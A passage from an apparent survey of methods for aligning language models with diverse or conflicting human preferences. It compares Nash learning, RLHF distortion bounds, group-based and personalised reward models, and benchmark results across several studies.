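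Now suppose the reference model writes a and b equally often and c so rarely that training can't make it common within the limit, so the choice is between a and b. A model trained with RLHF writes b because it has the higher score, though b is worth about an eighth as much as a on average. Nash learning uses direct comparisons instead, and a beats b in 71% of them, so the trained model writes a. In a similar example with κ = 10, RLHF's answer is about 500 times worse.

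The example requires the comparison data to differ greatly from what the reference model writes. Developers often use the reference model to generate the answers that people compare. For that case, Gölz and colleagues know only that RLHF can have a distortion of roughly κ when κ is large, and they leave open whether the distortion can be much worse.

They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, so its top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another. It also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and this kind of uneven pairing can make the distortion arbitrarily large.

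### What the guarantee leaves out

A guarantee of 2.53 still allows a large loss, and the guarantee weakens as people become more decisive. Suppose the students in the Pell Grant example follow the Bradley–Terry model, with utilities measured in its units. The utilities span 21 units, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives κ = 21. Grant advice then wins 42% of comparisons, so Nash learning without a penalty never gives it. Yet on the rescaled measure, the advice has 4.2 times the average utility of the alternative. This ratio is well below the bound of 10.5 for κ = 21, so a method with the best possible guarantee could still produce this outcome.

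The theory also treats each prompt separately and lets the policy take any distribution over answers within the limit, whereas a real language model has to generalise from one prompt to another. Gölz and colleagues also assume that everyone has the same κ and the same scale of utility. They note that high average utility is necessary for serving a diverse population but doesn't make the result fair.

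A randomised answer may also be unwelcome, as with the ensembles that pick a policy at random. Two people could describe the same symptoms and only one be told to see a doctor, even if the probabilities form an equilibrium. The developer could make the model always give its most probable answer, but when preferences form a cycle, a majority would prefer some other answer, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

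### Tests on language models

Munos and colleagues tested their method on Reddit summaries. Their preference model, which reads both answers together, predicted comparisons with about 78% accuracy, against 76% for a reward model. The improvement was small, and the reward model's score already captured most of what could be predicted.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a larger comparison in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*. They argue that a policy trained against one opponent can overfit to that opponent, so their method, MNPO, trains the policy against a weighted mixture of several of its earlier versions. They trained Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, in three rounds, and GPT-5-mini judged the answers. SPPO and INPO in the table are earlier two-player Nash methods.

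| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

MNPO did best on all three benchmarks. The clearest gain is on Arena-Hard, but that benchmark has 500 prompts, so each win rate is uncertain by about 4 points. The two-player methods were not consistently better than DPO.

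These results provide little evidence about conflicting preferences, because the training labels came from the reward model ArmoRM, and preferences based on scores can't form a cycle. Any benefit must have come from something other than handling cycles, such as steadier training or new answers in each round. A test of the main argument for Nash learning would need labels from people who disagree, with enough labels per pair to show where majority preferences form a cycle.

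### Several preference sources in one game

In the main version of MNPO, the extra players are copies of one policy from different points in training, and all of them are judged by the same preferences. Wu and colleagues also tried giving each player its own reward model. With three reward models, the resulting policies scored 56.0% to 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 50.3% to 51.2% on Arena-Hard. But in this version one player's gain is no longer another's loss, so the proof of convergence no longer applies. The method also produces a separate policy for each reward model, so a developer who needs a single policy still has to choose among them.

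Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, keep a single policy but give it each user's group memberships, such as age group or level of expertise, which can overlap. Their algorithm, GLHF, maintains a lottery for each group and serves each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. Each comparison updates every group the user belongs to. With enough data, each group gets the same distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

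They tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, and other people's ratings served as utilities for measuring the result. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the distortion for the group that fared worst.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
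|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning raised average utility in the coffee test but left several groups, including the worst-off, with less utility than random choice would have. Still, all these figures are far below what the theory allows. The simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite κ, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case. Both tests involve a handful of fixed options, so they don't show whether a language model could learn such a policy for open-ended requests.

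### Models that learn from one another

Sometimes nobody combines the preferences in one place. For example, several hospitals might each train a model on private data while also learning from the others' models. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, asks what voting rule such a network follows. The rule depends on two design choices: whether each model stays near its own reference model or near an average of the models it observes, and whether its answers are judged against a fixed standard or against the other models' current answers.

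In Vojnović's example, a central model prefers the first answer to the second by 6 units, and two others prefer the second by 1 unit. Influence in the network depends on how much the models attend to one another, and the central model has a quarter of it.

| Reference | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Fixed | The models disagree |
| Own | Shared | The models influence one another but still disagree |
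| Shared | Fixed | All settle on the first answer |
| Shared | Shared | All settle on the second answer |

With a shared reference and a fixed standard, the network maximises a weighted sum of rewards. This favours the first answer, which gets 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, over the second, which gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. When the standard is shared too, only win rates count, and the second answer is favoured. Even if the central model prefers the first answer in every comparison, its win rate is only 50 points above an even split, which contributes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The other two models prefer the second answer 73% of the time, or 23 points above an even split, which contributes 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17. In general, training with a shared standard leads to an approximate maximal lottery when averaged over rounds.

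Each model's weight in these rules is its influence divided by its own β, so a team that lowers its KL penalty also increases its model's weight, perhaps unintentionally. A faulty or manipulated model in a central position can decide the outcome for a very large network. Most of this is theory, but in one experiment three language models, each trained for a different attribute, settled on the answer that the weighted sum predicts.

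### A lottery that everyone accepts

Win rates and average utility both allow some people to lose. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, instead look for a lottery that meets every stakeholder's minimum standard. They have in mind decisions such as how to divide traffic between a powerful model and a safer one, where a safety team and a compliance team can each block the release. A stakeholder accepts a lottery if its expected utility reaches their threshold. In one of their examples, no single option satisfies all three stakeholders:

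| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

A lottery that uses the options 25%, 60% and 15% of the time satisfies everyone. The algorithm finds such lotteries without access to the utilities. It proposes a lottery and asks each stakeholder whether they accept it. When someone refuses, it asks that person about mixtures of an option they accept and one they reject, until it has located the boundary of what they will accept. It then proposes a lottery that respects all the boundaries found so far. The number of questions grows at most with the square of the number of stakeholders, and a randomised version usually needs fewer when there are many stakeholders.

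Sometimes no such lottery exists. If one person insists that the first of two options be chosen at least 60% of the time, and another insists on the same for the second, the algorithm reports that they can't both be satisfied. Choo and colleagues consider this useful because the developer then knows to create better options instead of searching for a compromise.

Thresholds avoid comparing one person's utility with another's, which was a problem for the max-min rule. But they give every stakeholder a veto, and someone who overstates their threshold can shift the lottery towards their favourite or block it altogether. The method also assumes that people judge a lottery by its average. A safety team might refuse any chance of a dangerous answer, however good the other outcomes are, so only lotteries that exclude that answer would pass.

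## How the strategies compare on the same data

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method on data and baselines they chose. Independent comparisons exist mainly for personalised reward models, and the methods perform worse in them than in the original papers. These comparisons also show that a reward model can predict people's choices well and still do little to improve a policy's answers.

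### Eight approaches on three datasets

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight approaches on three datasets whose raters disagree to very different degrees. The raters in P-SOUPS are simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style. For Reddit TL;DR, they used the five annotators who had labelled the most summaries. In their version of PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models serve as the raters.

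| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | How often the majority verdict matches each person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% |

The last column is the accuracy that a perfect model of the majority would reach for each person. The next table gives the average accuracy of each approach with the most training data.

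| Approach | How it uses the rater's identity | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | Not at all, and without training on these data | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Shared model | Not at all; learns one reward for everyone | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Conditional model | Puts the user's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Individual models | Trains one model per person | 86% | 62% | 80% |
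| Personalized RM | Learns a code for each person | 88% | 68% | 86% |
| Variational preference learning | Infers a hidden variable from past choices | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | Learns to predict a person's choices from a few examples | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Retrieved examples | Puts the person's three most relevant choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |

Personalized RM had the highest accuracy on all three datasets. Its training combines predictions made with and without a person's code, so people with similar tastes can benefit from one another's data. This requires a fair amount of data. On P-SOUPS, Personalized RM reached only 55% with 1,000 training comparisons, compared with 74% for individual models, but it led them 83% to 79% with 10,000.

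The choice of method mattered much less on TL;DR, the only dataset with human annotators. The existing reward model, which was not trained on these annotators' preferences, beat every approach except Personalized RM. A model that always predicted the majority preference would have scored at least 81%, so most of the errors came from failing to predict the preferences the annotators share, which better personalisation would not fix.

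### Minorities, newcomers and safety

One of the eight simulated people in PersonalLLM agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. Dong and colleagues report accuracy for each person, so we can compare this person with the average of the other seven.

| Approach | Other seven people | Minority user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 77% | 35% |
| Conditional model | 79% | 36% |
| Variational preference learning | 77% | 35% |
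| Personalized RM | 88% | 57% |
| Individual models | 82% | 71% |
| GPO | 71% | 81% |

Averaged over all eight people, Personalized RM scores about 3 points higher than the individual models, but it scores 14 points lower than they do for the minority user. GPO does best for the minority user but worse than chance for two of the others. Variational preference learning has the same score as the shared model, to the percentage point, for every person. Unless this is a copying error, the model was probably not using its personal variable, the failure that Kim and Kim later diagnosed.

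GPO did best for new users, reaching 83% with 30 comparisons from each, close to the 85% of individual models trained on the full data. The shared model scored 74%. Neither giving newcomers the model of the most similar existing person (73%) nor training the shared model further on their choices (71%) improved on that. But GPO scored at most 51% on P-SOUPS, so a developer could not count on this result when people's preferences sharply conflict.

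Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax". They took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe answers and correct reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench.

| Further training | Safety after PersonalLLM | Reasoning after PersonalLLM | Safety after P-SOUPS | Reasoning after P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
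| Shared model | 83% | 75% | 70% | 58% |
| Conditional model | 83% | 75% | 70% | 54% |
| Individual models | 88% | 83% | 82% | 77% |

The shared model lost more than the individual ones, so personalisation can't be the main cause. Further training on these data seems to cause the loss, perhaps most when contradictory choices leave the model little to learn but noise. On TL;DR, the individual models lost nothing on either test. These figures measure how reward models judge existing answers, and nobody trained a policy to see whether its own answers became less safe.

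The study has other limits. Two of the three datasets are synthetic, and their users never contradict themselves. No dataset has more than eight people, so the evidence about minorities comes from one simulated user. The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023.

### When the prompt states the preference

In the tests above, a model has to learn a person's taste from past choices. *RMGAP*, a benchmark from May 2026, instead states the preference in the prompt and checks whether a reward model takes it into account. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built its 1,097 items on chat, writing, reasoning and safety as follows:

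1. Take a request from an existing dataset, such as a question about what "armed robbery" means.
2. Have language models write four answers in clearly different styles. The styles vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.
3. Show a language model all four answers and have it write a new prompt for each, so that only that answer fits. A terse, formal answer gets a request for a precise legal definition. A chatty one gets a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.
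4. Reword each prompt twice without changing the preference.

Each answer is right for one of the four prompts and wrong for the other three, so general quality gives no advantage. A model that ranked the answers in the same order regardless of the prompt would get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the best of the four answers 25% of the time. The table includes this hypothetical model alongside some of the 24 configurations that Zhou and Li tested.

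| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four found | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank the answers | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to rank the answers | 58.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to score each answer | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Fixed order that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

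The best models miss the right answer about half the time. If a model with 70% accuracy on pairs made its mistakes independently, it would find the best of four only 0.7³ = 34% of the time. Skywork finds it 49% of the time, so its mistakes must cluster, with the model handling some prompts well and misreading others altogether. Size does not solve the problem either, since the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 only matches an 8-billion-parameter model trained to give scores, and it usually changes its ranking when somebody rewords the request. The last row shows why consistency is of little use without accuracy.

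Reasoning was the hardest area for the models that output a score. Skywork identified the best answer for 42% of reasoning prompts and 56% of chat prompts. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical solutions and explanations of code vary less in style, which makes the answers harder to tell apart. Models that generate their verdict as text did worst on writing, where the answers are longest.

The reward-model version of Tulu-3-8B ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO version 55.4%, so the scores implied by a DPO policy were a poor substitute for a trained reward model. URM, which predicts a normal distribution over scores, ranked 67.3% correctly. Two Skywork models of about the same size that predict single scores reached 64.7% and 68.0%, so predicting a distribution brought no obvious advantage.

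*RMGAP* did not test models that learn from a person's choices, such as PAL or variational preference learning. Language models wrote all its prompts and answers, and Zhou and Li did not train policies with the reward models. Its scores therefore measure how well a reward model follows a stated preference, which is only part of serving people with conflicting preferences.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real users, with 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of points the person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Gemini-3-Flash also did best as a judge, choosing correctly on about 75% of pairs. Of the methods the researchers trained, GPO and variational preference learning reached 65%, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model 59% and PAL 50%. The benchmark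 has only one question per person, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from several of a person's choices.

These scores only partly measure personalisation, because most of the models did not see the person's history. Those models could still beat chance, since human raters also found the preferred answers more helpful in general, rating them 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the other answers. Adding the person's past questions to the prompt made existing reward models less accurate. Their accuracy recovered when another model first turned the history into a list of what the person probably wanted.

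### From a better reward model to better answers

Ma and colleagues also checked whether a high score on their benchmark leads to better answers. They used six reward models both to pick the best of 16 answers from a small policy and to train that policy with reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor because two older benchmarks did even worse. With only six models, though, we could rule out chance only if the correlation exceeded about 0.8.

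In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of the same link. They argue that training a separate policy for each user costs too much, so they steer one shared policy with each user's personal reward during generation. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens, adds a multiple of the reward to each token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. They then measured how often this combined score favoured the answer the user chose, and called this measure policy accuracy.

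The comparison used a version of TL;DR with two opposed styles, the PRISM dataset of real conversations, and a new dataset, Pref-LaMP, in which the system writes a title for a researcher's abstract. The last column of the table shows the word overlap between the generated title and the researcher's own.

| Method | TL;DR, reward accuracy | TL;DR, policy accuracy | PRISM, reward accuracy | Pref-LaMP, reward accuracy | Pref-LaMP, word overlap |
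|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | – | 64.6% | – | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% | 64.5% | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRE | 82.6% | 81.0% | 56.5% | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Variational preference learning | 68.7% | 60.7% | 60.3% | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| PAL | 87.0% | – | 62.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | – | – | 48.9 |

LoRE learns a few shared reward functions and a mixture of them for each person. It clearly performed best on TL;DR, where people form two groups. On PRISM, where the new users were real people with about 14 choices each, a single model shared by everyone beat every personalised one. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that personal reward models help when disagreement is strong and simple, or when each person supplies a lot of data.

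On Pref-LaMP, the shared model and LoRE differ by 19 points in accuracy but produce equally good titles. Rezk and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't predict the quality of generated text. But both methods' titles scored within half a point of those generated without a reward, so the steering may have changed very little. The accuracy test is also questionable, because the rejected title belongs to a similar paper by someone else. A model can often reject it by checking which title fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the author's taste.

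The test shows that it is misleading to evaluate outputs with the same reward model used to steer them. The shared model scored the steered titles above the unsteered ones in 99.9% of cases, although overlap with the real titles had risen by only half a point.

The simplest method, putting eight of the person's past examples in the prompt, produced the best titles. It helped models with 3 billion parameters or more, but not at 0.5 billion. Dong and colleagues had found that retrieved examples didn't help, and attributed this to the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model, Llama-2. But a newer model less than half that size benefited from them, so likelier explanations are Llama-2's age and the difference between writing a title and judging a pair.

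Average scores can also hide complete failure for some users. Before proposing a new reward model, *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) compares two standard approaches to choosing among up to 30 drafts: a personal reward model for each user and a single shared one. On product reviews, the personal models' scores correlated slightly better with draft quality on average (0.43 to 0.40), yet these models selected worse reviews. For a quarter of the 20 users, the personal model's scores were nearly constant and gave almost no guidance, while the shared model had no such failures on this task. On titles for research papers, the shared model did no better than a random pick, because it tended to prefer the worse drafts for 46% of the papers.

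### Why the scores are hard to compare

These studies measure different things, and a method can do well on one measure by doing badly on another. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. A is worth 1 unit more than B to those who prefer A and 5 units less to those who prefer B, so its average value relative to B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 units. The table compares four models that are given no information about who is asking.

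| Predicted support for the majority's favourite | Accuracy on people's choices | Squared calibration error | Average worth of the answer it would pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 | −0.8 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.04 | −0.4 |
| 0% | 30% | 0.49 | 0 |

Always predicting the majority's choice gives the highest possible accuracy, and would score 100% if the test labels were the majority's choices, so accuracy gives a developer no reason to represent the minority. Measuring calibration to the vote shares does, but by that measure the model in the top row does worse than one that always predicts 50%. The model in the bottom row has the worst accuracy and calibration, but it picks the answer with the higher average worth.

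Measuring average worth requires utilities that nobody can observe in real people. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) instead have a language model play students with written profiles. For each question, the model compares every pair of six tutors' answers 16 times, making 240 choices in all, and the researchers fit a utility for each answer to these choices. They can then calculate regret, the utility a student loses by not seeing the best answer.

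No real student would make 240 choices about one question. To check the simulation, two of the researchers read the profiles and predicted the students' choices. The model's choices matched their predictions 74% and 73% of the time, and their predictions matched each other 69.6% of the time. This suggests that the simulated choices are about as plausible as another person's guesses, but not that they accurately predict what an actual student would choose.

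Automatic judges have a similar weakness. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* found that trained reward models had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers, and strong language models such as GPT-5.4 did about as well. Even trained human annotators agreed only moderately, which suggests that the person who asked should judge the answer.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works and argue that a claim to represent disagreement must specify what the model should do about it and whose judgements define success. A model might aim to present the range of views that people support, follow a stated perspective, or match how often people give each answer. The judgements might come from a whole population, a country or a smaller group. Only 29 of the 70 works met the review's criteria for stating both.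 Personalisation falls outside this scheme, because predicting one user's choices doesn't show that a model represents a population.

The table applies their distinction to the measures discussed here.

| Measure | Whose judgements it takes as the standard | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on majority verdicts | A whole population, reduced to one answer | Every minority view |
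| Calibration to vote shares | A whole population, with its proportions | Opposite errors for different groups |
| Match with a group's answer shares | A country or subgroup | Disagreement within the group, or too few respondents |
| Coverage of supported views | The people who proposed and checked the views | How common each view is |
| Accuracy on a person's own choices | One individual | People missing from the test |
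| Average utility or regret | Everyone tested, weighted by strength of preference | Who bears the losses |

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the second row with two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups correctly predicts 50% overall but is wrong by 60 points about each group. A small error can also hide a missing view. If people's answers split 70–20–10 and the model predicts 70–30–0, it misplaces only 10% of the total but omits the third view entirely. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers report results for each group, with its size and the uncertainty, alongside the overall figure.

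*RMGAP* tests whether a model follows a stated perspective, but it has no human reference. Differences in how the data were collected also make comparison harder. *Hidden Consensus* cites work by Dalia Ali and colleagues in which the mix of raters, the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method could all change how the trained model behaved.

### The strategies side by side

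No study has tested all the strategies on one dataset. Several, including most methods of training one policy on multiple rewards, appear to have no independent comparison. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses artificial data for which the best possible trade-offs are known, so no judge is needed. It reports that existing methods fall short of those trade-offs and that its own method comes close, but this comparison is not independent because the paper proposes one of the methods tested.

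Practical requirements may rule out some strategies before their accuracy is compared. *Which Preferences to Train On?* notes that combining specialist models' outputs during generation requires the models to share a vocabulary, and that writing target rewards into the prompt requires knowing each reward's range. Group-based methods assume stable groups, but Halpern and colleagues point out that people's preferences shift and that group membership can be unclear or confidential. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* cites a 2025 test by Frick in which reward models that output a mean and a spread performed about as well as a Bradley–Terry model.

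| Strategy | Data needed | What it preserves | Best comparative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model, or DPO | Compared pairs | Roughly the Borda order | The shared reward model beat all personalised ones on PRISM (Rezk and colleagues) |
| A spread of scores for each answer | Compared pairs, plus threshold judgements to fix the scale | How much an answer divides people | About equal to Bradley–Terry in Frick's test; no clear gain for URM (Zhou and Li) |
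| An ensemble matched to vote shares | Preferably several votes per pair | The vote shares | None outside the original paper |
| A separate model for each person | Many choices from each person | Each person's own ranking | Better for the minority user than Personalized RM, but slightly worse on average (Dong and colleagues) |
| A shared model with a code for each person | Choices labelled by rater | Personal differences, less reliably for rare tastes | Personalized RM won on three datasets (Dong and colleagues); PAL and variational preference learning varied widely |
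| Learning from a few examples | About 8 to 300 choices from a new user | Whatever the examples reveal | GPO did best for newcomers (Dong and colleagues); retrieved examples gave the best titles (Rezk and colleagues) |
| Max-min training over groups | Choices labelled by rater or group | The reward of the worst-off group | None outside papers that propose a method |
| Weighted rewards, RACO, mixed specialists | Labels or a reward model for each objective | The trade-off that the developer or user sets | None outside papers that propose a method |
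| Joint Preference Optimization | Choices between answers to different prompts | Relative quality across prompts, but not who disagreed | None outside the original paper |
| Nash learning | Compared pairs | Majority preferences, including cycles | None outside papers that propose a method |
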